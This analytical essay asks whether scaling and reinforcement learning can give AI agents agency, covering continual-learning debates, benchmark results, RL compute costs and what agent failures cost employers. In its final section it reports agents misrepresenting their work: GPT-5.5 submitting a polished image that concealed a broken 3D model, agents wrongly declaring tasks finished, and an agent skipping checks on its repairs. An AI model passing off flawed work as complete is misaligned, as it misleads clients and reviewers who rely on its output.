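Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for podcast jobs such as tidying his transcripts and picking clips. He rated the models five out of ten at them, and his main complaint was that they did not improve. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad. They became good after he rewrote those paragraphs himself, but by the end of the session the model had lost what it had learned about his taste. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and adjusting.

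Patel compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone to a line of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes better instructions for the next one. Nobody would learn to play like this, however good the instructions became. The example suits his case well because playing an instrument is a physical skill that text conveys badly. He makes a partial exception for software engineering, where most of what matters is already text. Much of AI research is programming, so his argument is weaker for AI research than for a video editor's job.

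Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, applies the same idea to discovery. He calls frozen networks amnesiacs, and knows of no person with amnesia for new events who has produced a major novelty. He also points out that models don't have to be frozen. An old technique called dynamic evaluation keeps training a model on text as it arrives, but companies don't use it in their products. The comparison with amnesia fits a model better between sessions than within one, since a context window can hold hundreds of pages.

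Gwern thinks language models lack both memory and the thinking people do when they have no task, when ideas come to them unprompted. He proposes imitating this thinking by having a model draw two random items from its memory and look for a connection. A second model would judge the result, and the system would store the good ones for later rounds. Most pairs would be useless, and he guesses that the process could make a system up to twenty times as expensive to run.

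The commenter thought that insights usually grow out of small successes that a person remembers and builds on, and that a model can't accumulate these successes because it keeps forgetting the early ones. He also quoted an argument about METR's first results, in which models' success rates fell steeply on longer tasks while people's seemed to level off. According to the argument, people keep learning as they work, so they eventually get past a step they failed at first, while a model with frozen weights reaches a point where more time barely helps.

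METR's data support only part of this. The human testers' performance declined more slowly than the models' as tasks got longer, but they still did much worse on long tasks than on short ones. The curve also compares separate tasks of different lengths, so it doesn't show what happens when someone who has failed a four-hour task gets another forty hours on it, which is what the argument is about.

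The human results are also poor evidence of how people learn in a job. METR describes its tasks as isolated and needing no prior knowledge of a particular codebase, so its testers had little chance to benefit from months of experience. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR has played down its human success rates because the testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks. The essay still argues for comparing models with people at each task length, rather than holding models to a fixed success rate, because people also fail more often on long tasks.

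### What Benson-Tilsen and Demski doubted

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thought the commenter was crediting the model with abilities that belong to people. He gave the example of feedback from one's own actions, which helps people so much because the rest of their mind can already use it to form new concepts. A model may not have that ability. Someone who imagines losing this feedback and then regaining it would notice how much better they would think, and might wrongly conclude that it would help a language model as much.

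He therefore expected that a model trained continually with roughly today's methods would keep acquiring partial concepts slowly, mostly from what is in its data. He didn't expect it to pick up new analogies quickly or rework its concepts as people do. If a model reached GPT-4's level from about ten times the text a well-read person reads in fifty years, he would find it very confusing and would shorten his timelines somewhat. He would shorten them much more if models came up with interesting concepts of their own.

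Demski's doubt was narrower and concerned a model that could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, without any error he could detect, but made basic mistakes when he asked something unlike a textbook example. The commenter attributed this sharp fall in performance to the lack of continual learning. Demski didn't see the connection, because learning after deployment seemed to him much like adding more training data, which had brought only modest progress on such problems. On this view, people learn better mainly because they generalise from fewer examples, and whether they keep learning matters less.

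Unlike Benson-Tilsen, Demski thought this could improve without a fundamentally new design. He cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person learns from. With some changes to the architecture and repeated passes over the same text, these models reached roughly the level of GPT-2. The commenter used the same result to argue that models learn inefficiently mainly because companies have had so much data that efficiency hardly mattered. But GPT-2 is far from being able to do research, and nobody in the thread showed that the method scales that far.

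In a reply that Patel published below his essay, Greenblatt questioned how much of the problem is about learning. He thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, but that no company had yet made this easy to use. In software engineering, the models of mid-2025 could not match a person given three hours, which he attributed mostly to the models being bad agents or confused. He agreed that models learn less than people from each experience and are worse at judging their own work, but he considered both differences of degree that were already shrinking.

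Someone could test these views by letting a model learn from months of work in one field, then giving it new problems of increasing difficulty. The commenter would expect the most improvement on the hard problems, so that performance falls more gradually as difficulty rises, as he thinks it does for people. Demski would expect improvement at most levels of difficulty, but would still expect performance to fall steeply. Benson-Tilsen would expect improvement on problems that resemble old ones, but little on those that need a concept new to the model.

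### How much agents learn from histories and notes

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured learning with frozen weights, using sequences of related problems in six fields. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so it benefits from remembering such details. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, which makes some of what the agent has learned false.

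The main measure, called gain, compares an agent that keeps its earlier experience with the same agent starting fresh on each problem. Gain is the improvement from experience divided by the largest improvement possible. If the agent scores 20% starting fresh and 40% with experience, the gain is 20/80, or 25%. The best system's gain was also about 25%. The table shows the average gain, in percent, for two models with different kinds of memory.

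| What the agent keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Its full history | 25.4 | 20.1 |
| Notes it rewrites as it goes | 18.2 | 7.8 |
| Memories that Mem0, a memory program, extracts and retrieves | not tested | 20.2 |
| A playbook it updates after each problem | not tested | 8.6 |
| The company's own harness, which summarises long histories | 23.9 | 14.6 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than systems built to manage memory. The results support this for the notes and for the playbook, which was also the most expensive option, but Mem0 did as well as the full history. Most of the figures have margins of error between 2.5 and 9 points, but no margin is given for Codex's.

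The more capable models did not learn more. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% with its full history, less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, though the difference is within the margins of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, while the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%. If agents' learning improved automatically as models grew, the more capable model in each pair should have gained more. However, two pairs of models are limited evidence, and a capable model may already have made the easiest improvements without its history, leaving less to gain.

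Agents also tended to hold on to wrong beliefs they formed early, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. A longer context window would not obviously fix this, since the feedback was already in the agent's input. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) argues that several tasks in one prompt can interfere with each other, much as successive rounds of training do, and can even make performance worse. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how outdated and low-quality entries build up in a memory store until they dominate the agent's search results, so a useful store also needs a way to remove entries.

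The feedback an agent gets probably matters more than what it writes down. *Learning on the Job* paired a frozen model with an external memory and compared it with the usual industry method, in which the agent searches a fixed collection of documents. When the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times the baseline. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times the baseline, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved. Some of this gain may come from recalling solutions to the same tasks, which is useful for routine work but less so for new problems.

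Newer models still often fail to build on their earlier work over long sequences of tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 sequences of five assignments, each based on a particular profession, and an agent must pass one assignment to unlock the next. With one chance to revise after feedback, the best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments and finished 23.3% of the sequences.

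This result is weaker evidence about learning than the test's name suggests. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached, regardless of what it had learned before, would finish about 24% of the sequences and pass about 46% of all assignments, both close to the actual figures. Claude may still have learned a good deal, since later assignments may be harder and experience could have offset the added difficulty. To find out, researchers would need to compare Claude with an agent that starts each assignment without its earlier experience, as in the study by Asawa and colleagues.

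### Changing the weights after deployment

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents that change their own weights, which Asawa and colleagues had not done. It used Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about 9 billion weights, on streams of related tasks in four settings: fixing bugs in one Python library, managing files through simulated apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and repairing queries for one database. The agent made 16 attempts at each new task, then learned from the results before moving on. Only the attempts made before this learning counted towards its score.

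They tried two ways of changing the weights. One was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at a task and makes the better ones more likely. The other was self-distillation, which trains the model to choose more as it would if it had extra information, such as a successful attempt or the grader's comments. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

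| How the agent learns | Library | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Successful attempts kept in context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Successful attempts in context, plus GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

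Keeping past attempts in the context window helped much more than either kind of weight change, because the agent soon rarely needed to look up how the apps worked. Agents that learned only through their weights looked things up about as often as before. Experience also helped with problems that had seemed out of reach. On the last bug in one stream, the agent without experience failed all 16 attempts, while the agent with past attempts in its context succeeded in 8.

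However, the same agent increasingly submitted its repairs on the database tasks without running any query to inspect the data or test the answer. Adding GRPO restored much of this checking, and the agent still didn't look up what it already knew. In the table, the combination scored only 2.2 points higher than context alone, a difference about the size of the statistical noise. But GRPO raised the average under all four rules for choosing which attempts to keep, by as much as 6.3 points, so the benefit is probably real.

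Each of the 16 attempts began in a fresh copy of the environment, and a grader scored every one. An agent doing real work would rarely have such good conditions for learning. For example, an agent negotiating with a supplier gets one attempt and may not find out for months whether it did well.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B and looks closely at forgetting. Neural networks often lose old abilities when they learn new ones, because the training changes weights that the old abilities depended on. The study trained the model on using tools, then on financial questions, then on biology. It measured forgetting as the average change in accuracy on earlier subjects between the end of their own training and the end of the whole sequence:

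B = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ (R(K,k) − R(k,k)), summed over k = 1 to K − 1.

K is the number of subjects and R(i,k) is accuracy on subject k after training on subject i. If accuracy has fallen by 10 points on tools and 20 on finance by the end, B is −15 points.

The worst forgetting came from GEPA, a method that doesn't change the model's weights. It repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. GEPA improved accuracy on the financial questions by nearly 40%, then lost almost all of that gain when it rewrote the instructions for biology. So an agent that stores its experience as text can also forget badly if new lessons replace old ones.

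Self-distillation did better here than in Mirtaheri and colleagues' test. In this version the teacher was the model as it stood before training on the current subject, so training pulled the model back towards its earlier behaviour. Self-distillation was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above where they had started. The researchers also tested whether the model could replace facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia without damaging the rest of its knowledge. In that test, the same pull made self-distillation slow to replace outdated facts. GRPO adapted best, although unreliable scores could easily mislead it.

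*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) makes this trade-off explicit. Its training rewards a model for absorbing new text into its weights and subtracts a penalty, weighted by a single number, for drift in what it absorbed earlier. Google researchers proposed nested learning in late 2025. In this approach, parts of the network update at different speeds, so that slow parts can preserve older knowledge while fast ones adapt.

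*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested agents on chains of actions where each action changes the situation for the next. Agents that learned from experience, whether through a playbook or through their weights, did better than untrained ones at every length, but their success still fell as the chains got longer. In Demski's argument with the commenter, this is closer to what Demski expected. Mirtaheri and colleagues' results on library bugs fit the commenter's view better, because experience more than doubled success on tasks that the agent usually failed. Both studies used small models, and neither set out to test whether experience produces new concepts, so neither answers Benson-Tilsen's objection.

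As of late 2026, the main commercial agents learn through their harnesses. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, Claude Cowork and Codex follow predefined procedures for saving memories and reusable skills, with some freedom to choose what to keep. Most systems that update a deployed agent's weights are research projects.

### Whether longer contexts and better notes count as scaling

Premise 5 uses "scaling" in a sense that excludes any new way of learning. A longer context window counts as scaling in this sense, because it takes more memory, more computation and training on longer texts, all of which the laboratories already do. Notes are a less clear case, because people design the harness that saves them. But ordinary reinforcement learning can train a model to write useful notes and act on them later, and the weights stay fixed while the agent works, so notes should count as scaling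 too. If longer context windows and notes turn out to be enough for long projects, premise 5 is false.

An agent whose own weights change as it works should count as a new method, even if the training algorithm is as familiar as GRPO, because laboratories would still have to solve harder problems. They would need to find a reliable way to score work that has no grader, stop each update from damaging older abilities, and check the safety of a model that changes every week. A product's name won't settle whether it counts as a new method. Patel predicted in December 2025 that laboratories would soon release something they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress but well short of what people do.

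Frequent retraining falls between the two. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Patel that companies might add a round of training every week, and eventually every day, using more and more data from real work. Retraining one model that all customers share would be scaling, since companies already do this, only more slowly. But if each customer's agent changes through its own work and keeps the changes, it has a kind of learning that today's agents lack.

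## How agency is trained and what more compute buys

Commercial agents keep the same weights while they work, so a model's agency at the start of a task comes from its training. Pretraining gives it much less agency than knowledge, because people mostly write down results. A public software project contains the finished program and perhaps a short note on each change. It rarely records the approaches a programmer tried that failed, what made her doubt them, or how she decided to give them up. A model that learns to predict such text learns what good programs look like, but gets few examples of someone turning a bad program into a good one.

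*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes how laboratories deal with this shortage. Before reinforcement learning, they add a stage called mid-training, in which the model predicts text that resembles the behaviour they want. Reinforcement learning needs this preparation because it can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. One suggestion is that evolution gives people a similar head start, an instinct for pursuing distant goals before they learn any particular job.

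### One update on a long task

When a model is trained on a task such as fixing a bug in a large program, it usually attempts the task several times. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 16 attempts at each maths problem. For the bug, a test gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the bug is gone and 0 if it isn't. If four of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus that average, which is 0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure. Most versions rescale these numbers without changing their signs. The procedure then adjusts the weights to make every token of the successful attempts more likely and every token of the failed ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the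 task.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whatever it contributed. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame is called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, gives the example of an agent that makes one wrong tool call at turn 3. The dozens of good actions that follow get the same penalty as the mistake.

Averaging over attempts helps, because a step that makes no difference should turn up at about the same rate in successes and failures. But with 16 attempts, luck still matters a good deal. If the agent read the error log first in the four successful attempts and no others, reading the log gets a total credit of 4 × 0.75 = 3. A useless habit that occurred by chance in three successes and five failures gets 3 × 0.75 − 5 × 0.25 = 1, a third as much. Judging by Zhang's figures for typical lengths, a long attempt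 has room for many such habits.

| Kind of task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problem | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition maths problem | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Household or shopping task in text | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Fixing a real software bug | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

### How much a pass or a fail can teach

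A pass-or-fail reward also limits how much a model can learn from each attempt. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. At a success rate of 50% this is 1 bit, the most it can be. On harder tasks the result is less of a surprise, and it is also less likely that a group of 16 attempts will contain both a success and a failure, which the update needs in order to do anything.

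| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts include both results |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | almost 100% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 2% |

The formula does not depend on how long an attempt lasts. A month-long project that the model completes 1% of the time yields 0.08 bits, as much as a one-minute puzzle with the same success rate. In his essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), Ord estimates that each pretraining token still offers about 3 bits late in training. An RL attempt offers at most 1 bit, though a hard maths problem takes more than 10,000 tokens and he guesses that one of METR's longer tasks takes about a million. For the longest tasks, he estimates that RL offers around a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

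A task that the model completes 99% of the time also yields only 0.08 bits per attempt. This is a problem for agents, which need very reliable steps because small error rates compound over a long task. The last gains in reliability have to come from attempts that nearly always succeed and so yield little information.

### Getting more from each attempt

Ord presents these figures as upper limits on what a model could learn, and acknowledges ways around them, such as rewarding partial success. If the reward is the number of tests a program passes out of ten, it has 11 possible values and can carry up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. He doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits this way, however fine the scale. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards for agents that plan trips under many constraints.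 Smaller models benefited from rewards that came in stages, while larger ones learned efficiently from simpler rewards.

Another way is to grade single steps. For a maths solution, a program can restart the model several times from just before a step and several times from just after it, then compare how often each set of attempts reaches the right answer. An agent's steps are harder to grade this way because the program would also have to restore every file, web page and database to its earlier state. Whether a search was a good idea also depends on what it returns, and Zhang notes that a choice that looks bad in hindsight may have been the best one given the information the agent had.

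*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes the two kinds of credit, and sets the mixture at each step according to how low a probability the model assigned to its own response. On household and shopping tasks, this method had the highest average success of those compared. But these are the short tasks in the first table, and the models had at most 7 billion weights.

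Training can also begin with easier tasks and move to harder ones as the model improves, which keeps its success rate away from zero. Khatri and colleagues stopped reusing problems once the model solved them 90% of the time, and training reached a higher ceiling. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, about 1,000 tasks of mixed difficulty worked best, both on the kind of task used in training and on other kinds. Training only on very hard problems can make a model much worse at simpler problems of a related kind, according to *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026). But starting with easy tasks has a drawback for agency, because easy tasks are usually short and give the model little practice at keeping track of a project.

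The best reply to the information argument is that some bits are far more useful than others. In Khatri and colleagues' main experiments, each update used 768 attempts, so ten updates carried at most 7,680 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. Yet *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that strong gains often appear within ten updates. According to the essay, most of the bits in pretraining go toward predicting exact words, which hardly affect whether a task succeeds, while a reward depends only on success. It notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation gives a signal on every token.

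If this is right, counting bits greatly understates what reinforcement learning can do, though the author calls the account speculative. The account also gives some reason for pessimism, because it implies that a few well-aimed bits can change an already trained model only slightly. They could improve agency the model already has but could hardly create it from nothing.

### Measured returns to more training

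Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring how success rises with reinforcement-learning compute. Their results fit an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

R₀ is the success rate before training, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent so far, and M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain. B sets the steepness of the curve. B was about 2 in one of the fits, and at that value doubling compute from M takes the model from 50% to 80% of the possible gain. Doubling it again takes the model to 94%, so further compute adds little. When the curve was fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, it closely predicted the second half.

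Adding compute alone therefore improves performance only up to a ceiling, but changes to the model or its training can raise that ceiling. In one comparison, fixing a small numerical mismatch between two parts of the system raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model reason for longer also raised it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. This last result favours scaling because it suggests that bigger models and more reinforcement learning strengthen each other. These results all come from maths and coding problems, though, and the researchers left agents that act over many turns to future work.

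In training agents, variety seems to matter more than quantity. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) trained 849 models on different mixtures of computer-generated tasks and derived a formula that predicts how well an agent will do on other tests. As the amount of data grows, adding new tools and databases becomes more effective than adding tasks that use the old ones. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of practice environments from none to 1,978, and the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Most of the improvement came with the first 500 environments.

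Training on longer tasks may take more compute without making each further improvement proportionally harder. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Hilton and colleagues, which found that the length of a task changes the coefficient of the scaling law but not its exponent (k but not a in y = k × C^a). If this held for language-model agents, learning a task ten times as long would take more compute by some fixed multiple, but each further improvement would require the same proportional increase in compute as before. Nobody has shown that it holds for tasks lasting days.

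### Ord's estimate of the cost

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, is much more pessimistic. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1, on a competition maths test. When o1 used 100 times as much compute to answer, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose about half as much, from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning would take two such increases, or 10,000 times the compute.

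He then estimates how much more reinforcement learning compute it would take to match one step in the series from GPT-1 to GPT-4, in which each model used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Earlier studies equate such a step with about 1,000 times more compute per answer. That is three factors of ten, and reinforcement learning would need twice as many, so its compute would have to grow a millionfold.

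Companies could afford this growth because they started with very little reinforcement learning. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to its successor o3 raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by (1 + 10)/2, or 5.5. A chart from xAI suggests that the two costs were already equal for Grok 4 by July 2025. In November 2025 Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from scaling reinforcement learning before growth stopped being cheap.

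Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this is a lot to conclude from the slopes on a few charts with no numbers on one axis. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' results, the best method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, a common method. If OpenAI's slope doubled, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold. OpenAI also had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was such a small share of its costs.

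Ord's argument that the cheap growth must end doesn't depend on the exact slope, and Epoch's reply doesn't refute it. The millionfold figure is much less certain, because it combines several rough conversions and comes from a maths test, where reinforcement learning mainly helps a model make use of longer reasoning. Epoch notes that reinforcement learning also lets models complete tasks, including many of METR's, that they previously couldn't do with any amount of computation per answer.

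### Whether practice at coding carries over

Ord suspects that reinforcement learning produces narrow skills because each attempt provides so little information. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody at the company had in mind, whereas reinforcement learning improves what the company chose to train. He recalls that training DeepMind's early game-playing agents on one game usually made it harder for them to learn a second. If agency works the same way, an agent could become excellent at programming and stay bad at running a shop.

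Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found it hard to predict how such training affects performance in other subjects. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not help on every test.

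To see why, they compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after the maths training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, although about 13% of the answers after training used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 tries before it. They conclude that training shifts a model's preferences among strategies. This helps on new tasks that need the preferred strategies and hurts on those that need a suppressed one. Training can also widen the range of problems a model solves. On a planning puzzle that Qwen rarely solved, the share of instances it solved at least once in 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%.

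Those tests involved single answers. For agents that use tools, practice in one environment seems to help less in others than a company would want. *ToolSpace* (2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion weights that other groups had trained on tool use. All scored below 10 on four tests that involve long tasks across several environments, including office work. *ToolSpace* argues that they had learned how to write a correct tool call but not how to combine tools. Its own training combines tools across environments, and it raised a larger model's score on one of the four tests from 8.2 to 45.8. These results suggest that current methods can teach models to combine tools, but that models are unlikely to learn this by practicing something else.

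Transfer also depends on the training environment. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents carried over more of what they learned when the environment gave them richer information and demanded more planning. Adding some irrelevant material to what the agents saw made them more robust in other environments, perhaps because they had to learn to pick out what mattered. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* reports strong transfer among maths, coding and science, but very little to abstract logic, which is much rarer in pretraining text.

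There is less evidence on whether learning to finish long coding projects helps with long projects of other kinds, which is the question that matters most here. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that most published work trains on a single field and reports gains in that field. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which Kimi K2.7 Code was trained on 1,700 expert-built tasks and then evaluated on six outside benchmarks. These include software builds that last several hours, longer than anything in training. But all six are coding benchmarks, so even a large gain on them would not show that an agent had become better at other kinds of work, such as negotiating with suppliers.

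### Untrained or untrainable

In the July 2025 thread, people disagreed about whether agents were weak because nobody had yet trained them properly. Demski thought Claude had played Pokémon impressively well for a model with no training in anything similar. He expected labs to add such tasks to training soon, and said he would be wrong if Claude 4 had already been trained on them. He also guessed that the first batch of practice games might be too small to make a difference.

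Vladimir Nesov, another participant, expected the models of 2026 to give a first reasonable view of what reinforcement learning with tools could do, and those of 2027 to make its limits clear. His reasons were that the method had started to work only in late 2024, with o3, that companies had only begun to build practice environments in quantity, and that the chips best suited to training large models this way were just arriving. He took no position on whether the method would succeed.

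Cole Wyeth, the commenter who had called agents weak, doubted that a lack of training explained the weakness. People had talked about language-model agents for years, and he would have been shocked if the leading laboratories had not been trying to train them. He also thought that a general agent should be tested on a task it had not trained for, and that Pokémon hardly qualified because the training text probably included whole playthroughs. He had seen no strong evidence that the failures would be easy to overcome, though he did not claim that training could never work. Another sceptic on LessWrong went further that year and predicted that reinforcement learning would produce agents with a fixed horizon, and that each extension would take steeply more compute because the models would never learn the general skill.

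METR's 50% horizon rose from about two hours for the agents of 2025 to at least 16 hours for the models of 2026, in less than a year. As far as outsiders know, this required no new learning method. So training can produce much more agency than the 2025 agents had, at least in work that a program can check.

The best evidence on unfamiliar tasks, which Wyeth cared about more, comes from the small new games of ARC-AGI-3. Demski had said he would lengthen his timelines significantly if models still played games worse than a child at the end of 2025, and their near-zero scores in March 2026 suggest that they still did. But the best score had risen so much by September that anyone who had concluded in the spring that the method was failing would have had to reconsider. Companies can build practice games that resemble the public ones, though, so we can't infer from the rise how an agent would cope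 with a kind of task nobody had anticipated.

The prediction of a fixed horizon is harder to test, because horizons and training compute grew together. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement-learning compute increased more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and rose similarly from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Even if each doubling of the horizon cost far more than the last, horizons could keep doubling every few months as long as companies could pay. A better test will be possible when spending on training can no longer grow so fast.

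### Limits on further scaling

Time could become a limit before money does. An update has to wait for attempts to finish, and running more attempts in parallel doesn't shorten any of them. Khatri and colleagues' longest run used 7,400 updates, which would take 20 years if each attempt took a day and each round of attempts started only after the previous update. Their system avoids some of the waiting by letting training run ahead of the attempts, but it worked best with a lead of about eight updates, so the run would still take two and a half years. A company could manage with far fewer updates if the first few dozen bring most of the gain, and agents often finish in hours what takes a person days. Learning from feedback that takes months to arrive, such as whether a product sold, would still be very slow.

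Training tasks are another constraint. Programs can now generate thousands of environments, but the gains shrink as the number grows, and each task needs a way to score the result. A software port is easy to score, but a research plan is much harder because even experts may disagree about it. More compute does little to ease this constraint unless models become good enough judges to do the scoring themselves.

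According to the financial argument, the main slowdown will come around 2030. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that compute and time horizons both grew about three- to fourfold a year in the past. The faster growth since 2024 added almost nothing to total spending because reinforcement learning was still a small part of the budget. Even the older, slower pace depended on rising spending, and continuing to scale after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Compute would then grow only about as fast as chips improve. If progress depends mainly on compute, a breakthrough in agency is more likely while compute is growing quickly than in the same number of years afterward.

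Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring the total to about $7 trillion a year. Power and chips would have to grow on a similar scale. According to a 2025 estimate posted on LessWrong, the largest training system a company could afford around 2030 would cost $300 billion, contain 3 million chips and draw 12 gigawatts. By comparison, xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, and the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 had a capacity of about 0.95 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. There is perhaps room for another tenfold increase in the size of a single system, but not for many such increases.

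Premise 5 could therefore turn out true for a purely economic reason, because scaling might be able to supply agency in principle but become too expensive before it does. Cheaper methods would let scaling continue for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, so an agent that is too expensive to use now may be affordable in two years. But part of that fall comes from training small models to imitate the best large ones, which can make existing abilities cheaper without improving the best models.

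## What a stuck agent costs an employer

A person usually still has to check what an agent produced, so cheaper computation helps an employer less than one might expect. According to Premise 3, agents that loop and drift cannot hold most jobs, and the commenter who blamed missing memory called them useless for the vast majority. Whether this is true depends on how often agents fail, whether and how soon anyone notices, and how long the failure takes to fix.

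### Loops and silent errors

Software can catch an action loop fairly easily. Even without a detector, a limit on time or spending ends the run, so the employer knows the most it can lose. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a test of long command-line tasks in nine fields, runs averaged 239 turns, 89 minutes and $10.80 in fees. Grok 4.5, the best of 17 models, passed 28.3% of the tasks, and the average model passed 6.4%. Even at the average pass rate, the fees come to about $170 for each task passed, a little more than the cost of an hour's work by a professional at $150 an hour.

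Many of the agents ran out of time with part of the work done, which an employer can see at once. Others stopped early, often because they checked their work badly and concluded it was finished. This leaves a silent error, a wrong result that looks right until a person examines it.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a case from the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 handed in an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator. The 3D model it was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures, but a client who looked only at the picture would have paid for the work.

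An employer could have another agent check the work, but the checker that the Center for AI Safety built accepts far too much from newer models. It opens the files and judges whether a client would accept them, and the Center tuned it to match human evaluators on earlier models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where the human evaluators accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where they accepted 8.33%. So people had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 work it accepted, and at least 56% of the Opus work. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing agents but not for deciding whether to pay for a particular job. The problem is that a checker has to operate professional software to examine the files, and today's agents are weak at that.

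A second agent can still improve the work before a person sees it. When the same researchers had a critic agent review each draft and send it back for changes, the results got better.

Most failures in paid work look like flawed or unfinished work rather than loops. In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 45.6% of the failed projects from the first agents tested were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files, and 14.8% were inconsistent. Some projects had more than one of these problems. A program can find an empty file, but someone has to compare the drawings to notice an inconsistency such as a house that changes shape between them.

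### What retries and review cost

Suppose a task would take a person *t* hours at a cost of *w* dollars an hour. An agent's attempt costs *c* dollars of computation for each of those hours, and a reviewer spends a fraction *r* of the *t* hours checking the result. One attempt therefore costs *ct* + *rwt*. If the agent succeeds with probability *P*, it needs 1/*P* attempts on average, so one with a 25% chance needs four. Dividing the total by the cost of a person, *wt*, gives

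relative cost = (*c*/*w* + *r*) / *P*.

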